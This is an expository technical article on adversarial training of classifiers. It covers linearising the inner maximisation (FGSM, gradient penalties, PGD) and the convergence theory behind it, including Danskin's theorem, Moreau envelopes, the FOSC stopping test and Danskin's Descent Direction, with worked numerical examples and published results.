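# Linearising the inner maximisation in adversarial training: when a first-order approximation supports a convergence guarantee

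## The min-max problem and what it means to linearise it

Adversarial training fits a classifier, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the classifier's answer. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters to make the average loss on the training examples small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Someone who knows the parameters of a network trained this way can alter every pixel of a photograph by an amount no viewer would notice and make the network misclassify it, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Adversarial training searches for the worst altered version of each training example and fits the model to that version.

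Adversarial training puts one optimisation problem inside another. To find the worst version of an image, a training program has to maximise the loss over all allowed changes, and no known efficient method is guaranteed to find that maximum for a neural network. A common shortcut replaces the loss with a linear function of the change, whose maximum over a simple set is easy to write down. Whether training with this shortcut still makes progress on the original problem depends on how large the allowed changes are and how sharply the loss curves.

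### The worst-case objective

A model has parameters θ, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x with correct label y. For one training example, f(θ, δ) is the model's loss on x + δ. The attacker may use any δ whose norm is at most r, the perturbation radius. The norm is usually either l-infinity, the largest change in any coordinate, or l2, the Euclidean length. For images, an l-infinity radius of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

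Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the training problem the form that is now standard:

minimise over θ the average over the data of φ(θ), where φ(θ) = max f(θ, δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The search for δ at fixed θ is the inner maximisation, and φ is the max-function. Each example has its own φ, but the formulas below use a single example to stay short. φ is a good target because if φ(θ) is small, no perturbation within the radius produces a large loss, whatever algorithm the attacker runs.

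The order of the two players matters because the attacker sees θ before choosing δ. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) illustrates this with the function f(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3, where δ is between −2 and 2. The max-function has its minimum at θ = 1, where the worst-case loss is 2/3. At θ = 0, δ = 0, neither player gains, to first order, by a small move of their own, but the worst-case loss at θ = 0 is 8/3, four times the minimum. A method that only looks for such a point can therefore stop at a bad model, which is one reason the theory works with φ rather than with equilibria of a game.

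### The maximiser of a linear function

Fix θ and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at δ = 0. The first-order Taylor approximation, or linearised loss, is

f(θ, δ) ≈ f(θ, 0) + g·δ.

Only the term g·δ in the linearised loss depends on the perturbation δ. In an l-infinity ball of radius r, each coordinate δᵢ can vary independently between −r and r, so gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ = r·sign(gᵢ). The maximiser is therefore δ = r·sign(g), which increases the linearised loss by r times the sum of the absolute values of g's coordinates.

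Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived this perturbation by the same argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It requires one gradient computation. They tested FGSM with r = 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten-digit images. A shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images, and a maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%.

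Over an l2 ball the coordinates share one budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ r‖g‖₂, with equality when δ points along the gradient, that is, at δ = r·g/‖g‖₂. The l1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest gradient entry. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, cover all these cases with one formula for the lₚ ball:

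δᵢ = r·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

In each case the gain is r times a norm of g, though not always the norm that limits δ. This is the dual norm, written ‖g‖\*, which is the largest value of g·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. The dual of l-infinity is l1, the dual of l1 is l-infinity, and l2 is its own dual. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain that the dual norm characterises adversarial rather than random noise because the attacker matches δ to g coordinate by coordinate, so the small contributions add up, whereas random ones would mostly cancel. They also prove that at initialisation, for many standard architectures, the l1 norm of g grows as the square root of the number of input coordinates, so a tiny change per pixel can produce a large change in the loss on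 a high-resolution image.

### Three ways to train with it

The closed-form maximiser leaves open what to do with it, and "linearising the inner problem" has meant at least three different procedures.

FGSM training uses the linear approximation only to choose the perturbation. It computes δ̂ = r·sign(g), evaluates the true loss f(θ, δ̂), and updates θ with the gradient of that loss while treating δ̂ as a constant. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss at δ̂, which reduced their maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Since δ̂ is one of the allowed perturbations, f(θ, δ̂) cannot exceed φ(θ). FGSM training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a much worse perturbation may exist elsewhere in the ball even when that bound is low.

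The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so the gradient does not reflect how the attack would change with θ. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this and also tried perturbations that depend smoothly on θ, so that learning could take the attacker's reaction into account, but they found a much weaker regularising effect.

The gradient penalty takes the linear approximation at face value and minimises its maximum,

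φ̂(θ) = f(θ, 0) + r‖g(θ)‖\*,

which is the clean loss plus r times the dual norm of the input gradient. No perturbed input appears in it. The difficulty has moved into g, which itself depends on θ, so a gradient step on φ̂ needs second derivatives of the loss: once in the input and once in the parameters. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) recalls that early proposals for such penalties got stuck on this derivative and fell back on layer-by-layer approximations. Automatic differentiation has made it routine. According to *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (2018), the extra cost is one more backward pass through the network.

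Lyu and colleagues derived the penalty for every lₚ ball from the min-max problem, but their experiments were closer to FGSM training. They computed the perturbation from the formula and minimised the loss at the perturbed input, mostly with p = 2. They objected to the l1 penalty that corresponds to FGSM because it does not treat all directions of the gradient alike. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, to first order in r, training on half clean and half perturbed examples is equivalent to training on the clean loss plus (r/2)‖g‖\*. For l2 attacks this recovers double backpropagation, a regulariser that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation.

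The phrase "to first order" can hide a good deal, so it helps to compare the two updates directly. Write M for the matrix of mixed second derivatives of f at δ = 0, which converts a small perturbation into the change it causes in the θ-gradient. One step on the gradient penalty uses the vector

∇_θ f(θ, 0) + Mδ̂.

FGSM training uses the gradient ∇_θ f(θ, δ̂), whose Taylor expansion gives the same two terms plus a remainder of order r². When the radius is small, FGSM training therefore approximates the gradient-penalty step without computing second derivatives. At a larger radius the remainder matters, and the two methods can update the parameters in different directions.

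The standing complaint against penalties of this type, which *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats, is that they constrain the model only very near the training examples. A recent relative has the same limit. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the inner maximisation by a penalty built on a local affine description of the network, and acknowledges that the description holds in a single affine cell close to the input, whereas an attack that takes many gradient steps can cross into other cells. (A network of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, is affine on each of a great many such cells.)

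The remaining variant adds a quadratic term to the linear one. Given a starting perturbation z, with g now taken at z, it maximises

g·(δ − z) − (λ/2)‖δ − z‖₂²

over the allowed set, for some λ > 0. Completing the square shows that the maximiser is the point of the allowed set nearest to z + g/λ, and a convex set has exactly one nearest point. With z = 0 and an l-infinity ball, this means dividing each gradient entry by λ and clipping the result to the range from −r to r. A purely linear function gives no such uniqueness: if gᵢ = 0, every value of δᵢ is equally good, and when gᵢ passes through zero the FGSM perturbation jumps from one face of the box to the opposite one. With the quadratic term the perturbation moves continuously as θ changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, build a training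 algorithm on this property.

A convergence theorem for one of these procedures does not automatically cover the others. For instance, Ostrovskii and colleagues study the problem min over θ of max over δ of the Taylor approximation. With a first-order expansion around δ = 0, this is the gradient-penalty problem. Much of what practitioners call fast adversarial training instead evaluates the true loss at a perturbation from a single gradient-sign step.

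### A model with two weights

A logistic regression example illustrates the differences numerically. The model has weights w = (2, −1) and no bias, and the input x = (1, 1) has label +1. The margin, which is the label times the score w·x, is 1, so the loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) is 0.313. The attacker can change each coordinate by at most r = 0.1.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −0.269·(2, −1), so the linear step gives δ = (−0.1, 0.1). This is the exact worst perturbation because the loss depends on δ only through the score and falls as the score rises, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. The margin drops by r‖w‖₁ = 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, and the true worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−0.7)) = 0.403. The linearised loss is lower, at 0.313 + 0.1 × 0.269 × 3 = 0.394, because the logistic loss curves upward and lies above its tangent.

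| What the update minimises | Perturbation | Loss value | Gradient in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | (0, 0) | 0.313 | (−0.269, −0.269) |
| True loss at the FGSM perturbation (here also φ) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.403 | (−0.299, −0.365) |
| Clean loss plus gradient penalty | implicit | 0.394 | (−0.301, −0.355) |
| True loss at the quadratic step, λ = 4 | (−0.1, 0.067) | 0.392 | (−0.292, −0.346) |

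A linear approximation can find the exact worst-case perturbation and still slightly misestimate the loss there. The error grows quickly with the radius. At r = 0.5, the same calculation predicts a worst-case loss of 0.717, but the true value is 0.974. The quadratic step is a slightly weaker attack because it moves the second coordinate only part of the way. With any λ below about 2.7, the step would land on the FGSM corner again.

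Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to write adversarial training of logistic regression in closed form, as ordinary training with r‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin. They compared this with l1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay keeps penalising the weights however well the model does, whereas the effect of the adversarial term fades once the margins are large. In classifying threes and sevens, their undefended logistic model had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under the attack with r = 0.25.

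The exactness is lost once the loss depends on more than one linear score. With several classes, usually no single perturbation lines up with every class's weight vector, and Lyu and colleagues saw no easy exact solution even for linear regression with a weight matrix.

In deeper models the perturbation itself can be badly wrong, as the cubic example from the beginning shows. Linearising θδ − δ³/3 around δ = 0 leaves only θδ, whose maximum over −2 ≤ δ ≤ 2 is 2|θ|. This is smallest at θ = 0, where the true worst-case loss is four times its minimum. FGSM training also moves towards θ = 0, since its gradient in θ is 2 for positive θ and −2 for negative θ. If δ may range only from −r to r, the linearised minimiser is still 0, while the true minimiser is r²/4. The gap between them is 1 for r = 2 and 0.01 for r = 0.2.

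### Danskin's theorem

Suppose now that the inner maximisation has been no trouble and the exact worst perturbation is at hand. To reduce φ one needs its gradient, and φ depends on θ in two ways: directly, and through the worst perturbation, which shifts when θ shifts. A theorem that Danskin published in 1967 removes the second dependence. It needs the set of allowed perturbations to be compact (closed and bounded, for the balls used here), f to be differentiable in θ for every δ, and the gradient ∇_θ f to be continuous in θ and δ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, equal to the largest value of h·∇_θ f(θ, δ\*) over all maximisers δ\*. If there is only one maximiser, φ is differentiable at θ and

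∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ f(θ, δ\*).

So the training program can find the worst perturbation δ\* and then differentiate the loss as if δ\* were part of the data, because shifting a perturbation that is already optimal has no first-order effect on the maximum. In the logistic table, the second row gives the exact gradient of φ even though the calculation treated δ as a constant. Treating δ\* as a constant is not enough when the attack maximises something other than the training loss, as it may in the bilevel formulation of Zhang and colleagues.

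Neural networks make each of the conditions hard to meet. ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points. Mądry and colleagues argue that these points can be ignored because they have measure zero and training will not land on them. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) takes a more careful approach, using a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses. That version still requires at least one exactly optimal perturbation, and a non-optimal one can yield a zero update, which stalls training. In practice, projected gradient descent (PGD) finds the perturbation by repeating small gradient steps and projecting back into the ball, so the result only approximately maximises the loss. Danskin's theorem then "does not strictly apply" (*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, 2019), although this kind of training seems to work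 well empirically.

Mądry and colleagues left out the uniqueness condition when they stated as a corollary that the negative gradient at any exact maximiser, unless it is zero, is a direction in which φ falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample in which a step along the negative gradient raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

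Suppose two perturbations tie for worst, with θ-gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step along −(1, 2) lowers the loss at the first perturbation but raises it at the second at a rate of 3, so φ, the larger of the two losses, rises. A step along (−1, 0) lowers both. The proof of the corollary shows only that φ rises along the gradient, and where φ has a kink it may also rise in the opposite direction. This example does not show how often exact ties occur in training. Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training still does better than their corrected direction on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain this.

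### Smoothness constants and stationary points

Convergence theorems need to know how fast gradients can change. Three constants carry most of that information, each of them a bound that must hold for all parameters and all allowed perturbations:

- L_θθ bounds how fast the θ-gradient changes when θ changes.
- L_θδ bounds how fast the θ-gradient changes when δ changes. This is the coupling between the two players: if it were zero, the attack would have no influence on the direction in which the parameters should move.
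- L_δδ bounds how fast the δ-gradient changes when δ changes, in other words how far the loss can bend away from its linear approximation. The error of the linearised loss at a perturbation δ is at most ½·L_δδ·‖δ‖₂².

In the logistic example, L_δδ is ‖w‖₂²/4 = 1.25 and the FGSM perturbation has squared length 0.02, so the bound is 0.0125. The actual error is 0.009. The table also shows the coupling between the perturbation and the weight gradient. Moving δ from zero to the FGSM corner, a distance of 0.141, changes that gradient by 0.101, so L_θδ must be at least 0.71. The value of L_δδ depends on the weights. If training can make them arbitrarily large, no finite L_δδ exists even for this two-weight model, which is why theorems of this kind usually need bounded parameters as well.

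When L_θθ is finite, φ may have kinks, but it is weakly convex, meaning that adding a quadratic makes it convex. For each fixed δ, adding (L_θθ/2)‖θ‖² to f makes it convex in θ. The maximum of these functions over δ is φ + (L_θθ/2)‖θ‖², which is convex because a maximum of convex functions is convex.

Kinks spoil the usual test for having arrived, namely a small gradient. In the cubic example, φ comes down to its minimum at θ = 1 with slope −2 and leaves it with slope 1, because the perturbations −2 and 1 tie there. At θ = 1.01, almost on top of the minimum, the slope is still about 1. The Moreau envelope repairs the test. It is a smoothed copy of φ,

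φ_c(θ) = min over u of φ(u) + (c/2)‖u − θ‖²,

where c is larger than L_θθ, and the usual choice is c = 2L_θθ. One can picture a V-shaped valley with a small bowl fitted into its point. Away from the bottom the copy has nearly the slope of the walls, and inside the bowl the slope shrinks steadily to zero. In the cubic example, where f is linear in θ and any positive c will do, c = 10 gives a bowl that reaches from 0.8 to 1.1 and a slope of 0.1 at θ = 1.01.

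Ostrovskii and colleagues call a point ε-stationary if the gradient of the Moreau envelope has norm at most ε there. When θ is unconstrained, this means that there is a point within a distance of ε/(2L_θθ) at which some weighted average of the gradients at the tied worst perturbations has norm at most ε.

A neural network's loss is nonconvex in θ, so no known method could guarantee a global minimum in reasonable time, even if the attacker had only one allowed perturbation and φ were an ordinary training loss. The theorems instead use a descent argument to show that the envelope's gradient norm falls below ε after a limited number of steps. This guarantees an ε-stationary point, regardless of the worst-case loss there.

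## Solving the attack almost exactly

Training can reach an ε-stationary point of φ without a linear model of the loss if each step finds a perturbation close enough to the worst one. This is the main argument for computing many gradients for each attack instead of one. The weak convexity of φ determines how close the perturbation must be.

### How good the attack has to be

Suppose an attack returns a perturbation δ̂ whose loss is at most ν below the true maximum, so f(θ, δ̂) ≥ φ(θ) − ν. Let v = ∇_θ f(θ, δ̂) be the gradient that training then uses. Let u be the minimiser in the definition of the Moreau envelope at θ, with the usual c = 2L_θθ. The gradient of the envelope at θ is G = 2L_θθ(θ − u).

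L_θθ limits how fast f can bend downwards in θ, and φ is at least as large as f everywhere, so

φ(u) ≥ φ(θ) − ν + v·(u − θ) − (L_θθ/2)‖u − θ‖².

Because u minimises a strongly convex function, φ(u) also lies below φ(θ) by at least (3L_θθ/2)‖u − θ‖². Combining the two inequalities gives

v·G ≥ ½‖G‖² − 2L_θθν.

A short enough step along −v therefore lowers the envelope whenever ‖G‖ exceeds 2√(L_θθν). If the attack is exact, ν is zero, and such a step lowers the envelope whenever G is nonzero. If L_θθ = 1 and ν = 0.01, the step is guaranteed to lower the envelope as long as ‖G‖ exceeds 0.2.

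None of this depends on the shape of the loss as a function of δ, so the maximiser need not be unique and L_δδ may be infinite. The only difficulty is ν, which nobody can determine directly from a neural network. An FGSM step also leaves some ν, but a single gradient doesn't show how large it is.

### PGD training

PGD reduces ν by linearising repeatedly. Each step computes the input gradient g at the current perturbation, moves every coordinate by a small amount α in the direction of sign(g), and clips the result to the range from −r to r. The linear approximation only has to be accurate over a distance α, because the next step computes a new one.

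Mądry and colleagues trained on perturbations of this kind. For MNIST, with r = 0.3, they used 40 steps of size 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used r = 8/255 and seven steps of size 2/255. Each attack started from a random point in the box. They saw no benefit in using several starts per update, since every example gets a new start the next time it is used.

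Their CIFAR-10 results show how misleading one linear step can be at this radius. A wide residual network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 95.1% of test images perturbed by FGSM but none of those perturbed by PGD. The same network trained with PGD reached 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. The drop from 50.0% to 45.8% shows that the seven-step attack used in training did not fully maximise the loss.

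Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the box, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no outliers. This is good evidence that more restarts of the same method would gain little. It is weaker evidence about ν, because every run could miss a higher maximum with a small basin of attraction, and they concede that their experiments do not exclude such isolated maxima.

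They also acknowledge that the exact assumptions of Danskin's theorem fail for their networks and for approximate maximisers. To handle approximate maximisers, they propose shrinking the allowed set to a region in which the local maximum that PGD found is the global one. Danskin's theorem then applies to the smaller set, and a gradient step reduces the loss at that adversarial example. But the region changes with every update, so a sequence of such steps need not reduce φ. Their remaining evidence is that the loss on the PGD examples fell steadily throughout training, but this loss is a lower bound on φ and could fall while φ does not.

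A fixed number of steps is also a crude stopping rule for an attack. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* examined AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks for testing trained models. On 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the number of iterations needed to find the best perturbation varied greatly between images, and the package's default limit often stopped the search too early. Even limits of 500 and 1,000 iterations could be too low. The paper's remedy is a solver that stops when an estimate of stationarity falls below a tolerance.

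### The linearised loss as a stopping test

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, brought a test of this kind into training itself. They call it the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It is the largest gain that the linearised loss still promises from the current perturbation:

c(δ) = max g·(δ′ − δ) over all δ′ with ‖δ′‖∞ ≤ r,

where g is the input gradient at δ, not at the clean input. Optimisers know this quantity as the Frank–Wolfe gap.

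The term −g·δ does not depend on δ′, and by the FGSM calculation the maximum of g·δ′ over the box is r‖g‖₁, so

c(δ) = r‖g‖₁ − g·δ = Σᵢ (r|gᵢ| − gᵢδᵢ).

No term in the sum can be negative, because |δᵢ| ≤ r. The sum is zero exactly when every coordinate either has a zero gradient or is at the face of the box towards which its gradient points. In the two-weight logistic model, c is 0.081 at the clean input, which is FGSM's first-order estimate of the gain, and zero at the FGSM corner, where the attack is finished.

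Unlike FGSM training, the program uses the linear model only to decide whether to take another step. It still takes ascent steps on the true loss and trains on that loss. An error in the linear model wastes computation or makes the stopping rule less accurate, but it does not change the objective.

If the loss is concave in δ, a small c guarantees that the attack is close to optimal. The loss then lies below each of its tangents, so φ(θ) − f(θ, δ) ≤ c(δ) and FOSC bounds the unknown ν. Without concavity, c can be zero at a poor attack. An example is the loss θδ − δ³/3 with δ between −2 and 2 and θ = 0.5. At δ = 0.707 the gradient in δ vanishes and c = 0, but the loss is only 0.236, whereas the worst perturbation, δ = −2, gives 1.667. The θ-gradient is 0.707 at δ = 0.707 and −2 at δ = −2, so training on an attack that stops at 0.707 moves θ away from the minimum of φ, even though c = 0.

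On real networks, FOSC tracks attack strength. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and sorted its PGD examples into 20 groups by their value of c, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy rose and loss fell roughly linearly as c increased. In a second experiment, they trained models with 20 PGD steps of various sizes. Steps of r/2 or r/4 produced the most robust models. The attacks on these models had values of c closer to zero, although the losses of the training attacks were distributed almost identically across all the models. Changing the number of steps from 10 to 40 at a fixed size of r/6 had little effect on c or robustness.

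### The theorem of Wang and colleagues

Their convergence theorem needs three assumptions.

- Smoothness: L_θθ and L_θδ are finite, and so is L_δθ, which bounds how fast the δ-gradient changes with θ.
- Local strong concavity: within the box around every training example, the loss as a function of δ lies below each of its tangents by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance, for some μ > 0. This must hold for every θ.
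- Bounded variance: the gradient on a random mini-batch, taken at the exact worst perturbations, differs from the full gradient by at most σ² in mean square.

Strong concavity does most of the work. It leaves a single worst perturbation δ\*, so φ has an ordinary gradient and the proof needs no Moreau envelope. It also keeps δ\* from jumping: when θ moves by some distance, δ\* moves by at most L_δθ/μ times that distance. The gradient of φ therefore changes at a rate of at most

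L = L_θθ + L_θδL_δθ/μ.

Finally, it bounds the distance between δ̂ and δ\* by √(κ/μ) when the attack stops with c(δ̂) ≤ κ. The error in the parameter gradient is then at most L_θδ√(κ/μ), where L_θδ is the coupling constant.

Let φ now stand for the average over the training set, let Δ be the difference between its initial value and its minimum, and let the program make T ≥ ΔL/σ² updates with step size √(Δ/(TLσ²)). The theorem then states that

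average over the T updates of E‖∇φ(θ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L_θδ²κ/μ.

The first term shrinks with more updates. Bringing it below ε² takes about 16σ²LΔ/ε⁴ updates, the same dependence on ε as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth nonconvex loss. The second term is a floor caused by the inexact attack, and further training does not lower it. For L_θδ = 1, μ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the floor is 0.2, which corresponds to a gradient norm of about 0.45. Halving that norm requires dividing κ by four.

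L_δδ does not appear in the bound, so the loss can curve arbitrarily sharply in δ as long as it is concave in δ. This condition is very restrictive, and even the logistic model violates it because its loss is convex in δ. A later section covers whether networks come close to satisfying it.

Wang and colleagues took the smoothness assumption and the idea of the proof from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018), where the strong concavity has a firmer basis. That method replaces the hard limit on the perturbation by a price. In its simplest form the attacker maximises

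f(θ, δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖₂².

The loss curves upwards at a rate of at most L_δδ, so for any γ above L_δδ the penalised objective is strongly concave with μ = γ − L_δδ. Gradient ascent then finds its unique maximum. Strong concavity now follows from the choice of γ, but L_δδ must be finite, and choosing γ requires a known upper bound on it.

The penalised problem differs from the fixed-radius problem. A large penalty weight γ keeps the perturbation small. In the logistic model, γ = 10 gives the perturbation (−0.060, 0.030), although the box with r = 0.1 would allow (−0.1, 0.1). Solving the penalised problem also gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives only lower bounds. For perturbations of Euclidean length at most R, the loss cannot exceed the penalised maximum plus γR²/2. With R = 0.141, which is enough to contain the box, this bound is 0.433, and the true worst-case loss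 in the box is 0.403.

### Training with a tightening tolerance

Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that the benefit of a smaller κ depends on the stage of training, although the theorem suggests that smaller is always better. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes through the training set), the final model was more robust. PGD also solved the inner problem better late in training, when the share of examples with c below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

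Their method, dynamic adversarial training, therefore starts with a loose tolerance of 0.5 and lowers it linearly to zero at epoch 100 on CIFAR-10. PGD stops on an example once c falls below the current tolerance or after ten steps, whichever comes first. The proof of the theorem also works when the tolerance changes between updates, and the floor then depends on the average tolerance. But because of the ten-step limit, an attack can end with c still above the tolerance, and the bound then doesn't cover that update.

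The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255. "Curriculum" is an earlier method that increases the number of PGD steps during training. The last column uses Carlini and Wagner's attack, which maximises a difference between class scores instead of the usual loss.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer, standard PGD | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
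| Eight-layer, curriculum | 72.40 | 50.47 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Eight-layer, dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide residual, standard PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide residual, curriculum | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Wide residual, dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

On the wide network, the dynamic method gained 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD and 0.5 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Most of the improvement is against weaker attacks, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs. On MNIST, the dynamic method reached 91.27% under 20-step PGD, compared with 90.62% for standard training.

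These experiments support FOSC as a monitoring tool more clearly than they support the theorem. The theorem bounds a gradient norm, which the experiments did not measure, and it does not explain why weak attacks early in training should lead to a more robust model.

### When several perturbations tie

Strong concavity also rules out ties between worst perturbations. Latorre and colleagues showed that when there are ties, a gradient step can raise φ even after a perfect attack. Volkan Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a counterexample in his lecture slides, *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*. He takes f(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives the gradient 1, and a step of any length in the negative direction raises φ.

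In this example θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction could have lowered φ. The earlier example with tied gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) corresponds to φ(θ) = θ₁ + 2|θ₂| at θ₂ = 0. It is more damaging because descent directions exist there, but neither negative gradient is one of them.

Exact ties may be rare in training, but near ties do similar harm at ordinary step sizes. At θ₂ = 0.01 the worst perturbation is unique and its gradient is (1, 2). A tiny step along −(1, 2) lowers φ, but a step with learning rate 0.1 carries θ₂ across the kink to −0.19 and raises φ by 0.26. Near ties also appear to be common. According to Cevher's slides, attacks from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. This agrees with what Mądry and colleagues saw in their restarts.

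*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a fuller version of Danskin's theorem that covers losses convex in the parameters. In this case, the subgradients of φ at θ are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied maximisers. A subgradient is the slope of a plane that touches φ at θ and never rises above it. The gradient at any one maximiser is therefore a subgradient. A subgradient step may increase φ and still, if it is short, bring θ closer to a minimiser.

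The inequality v·G ≥ ½‖G‖² − 2L_θθν extends this reasoning to nonconvex losses with finite L_θθ. In the example with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), the envelope's gradient at θ = 0 is (1, 0). A small step along −(1, 2) raises φ but lowers the envelope at a rate of 1. If the next step uses the other perturbation, the movements in the second coordinate cancel and the two steps together go along −(1, 0). So the counterexample disproves the claim that each step reduces the worst-case loss, but not convergence in the sense of the Moreau envelope.

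Latorre and colleagues propose to avoid the zigzag by combining gradients from several attacks. Given k candidate perturbations with parameter gradients v₁, …, v_k, their method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and make the weighted average w = Σ αᵢvᵢ as short as possible. It then steps along −w, rescaled to length one. Because w is the shortest such average, vᵢ·w ≥ ‖w‖² for every i, so if w is not zero, a small step lowers the loss at all k perturbations at once. For the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), the weights are one half each and w = (1, 0). In Cevher's example, the perturbations 1 and −1 give w = 0, which is correct because no descent direction exists. The inequality holds only for the perturbations that the k attacks found, so the loss at a maximiser they missed may still rise.

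On CIFAR-10, in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, robust accuracy rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. This is the setting closest to the theory. The advantage did not appear in the ReLU networks with batch normalisation mentioned earlier.

Such gains need careful measurement, as a later study of text classifiers shows. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied DDi to a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Under a word-substitution attack, the DDi model kept 61.1% accuracy and an ordinarily trained model kept 20.4%. But the DDi model also assigned almost 100% probability to nearly every answer, which leaves an attacker little signal about which substitution helps. An ordinary model reached 59.3% when Raina and colleagues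 scaled up its confidence without changing its decisions. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared once the attacker rescaled the confidence.

Using ablations, they traced the overconfidence to rescaling the gradient to length one. Ordinary training with the same rescaling reached 53.0% without combining any gradients. Cevher is also an author of this paper. The result concerns only one component of DDi, in text models. It does not show whether combining gradients helps by itself, or that the image results have the same cause.

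### Choosing from a finite set of attacks

Combining several attacks can also remove the nonconcave inner problem altogether. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, did this for image classifiers by limiting the attacker to one perturbation per class. For each class j, a multi-step attack looks for a perturbation δⱼ that raises the score of class j relative to the correct one. With ten classes, this gives ten candidate perturbations, and the worst-case loss over the candidates is

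max over j of f(θ, δⱼ) = max over t of Σⱼ tⱼ f(θ, δⱼ),

where the weights tⱼ are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides agree because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The right-hand side is linear in t, and therefore concave, however irregular the network's loss is as a function of δ.

Subtracting a small quadratic term (λ/2)‖t‖² makes the problem strongly concave with modulus λ. The optimal weights are then unique and change continuously with the losses, and the parameter gradient is a weighted combination of the gradients at the ten perturbations. The strong concavity that some theorems require therefore holds without any assumption about the network's curvature in δ.

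The difficulty now lies in choosing the candidates. Like the loss in FGSM training, the surrogate is only a lower bound on φ. The candidates also change with θ, so a convergence guarantee for the surrogate has to account for that change, either by differentiating through the attack steps or by treating the candidates as fixed. A stationary point of the surrogate therefore need not be a stationary point of φ.

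### Cost in gradient evaluations

One gradient evaluation here means a forward and a backward pass over the mini-batch. It can return the gradient with respect to the input, the parameters, or both.

| Method | Evaluations per parameter update | With K = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM training | 2 | 2 |
| PGD with K steps | K + 1 | 8 |
| PGD with the FOSC test | at most K + 1 | at most 8 |
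| DDi with k attacks of K steps | k(K + 1) | 16 for k = 2 |
| One attack for each of ten classes | 10K + 1 to 10(K + 1) | 71 to 80 |

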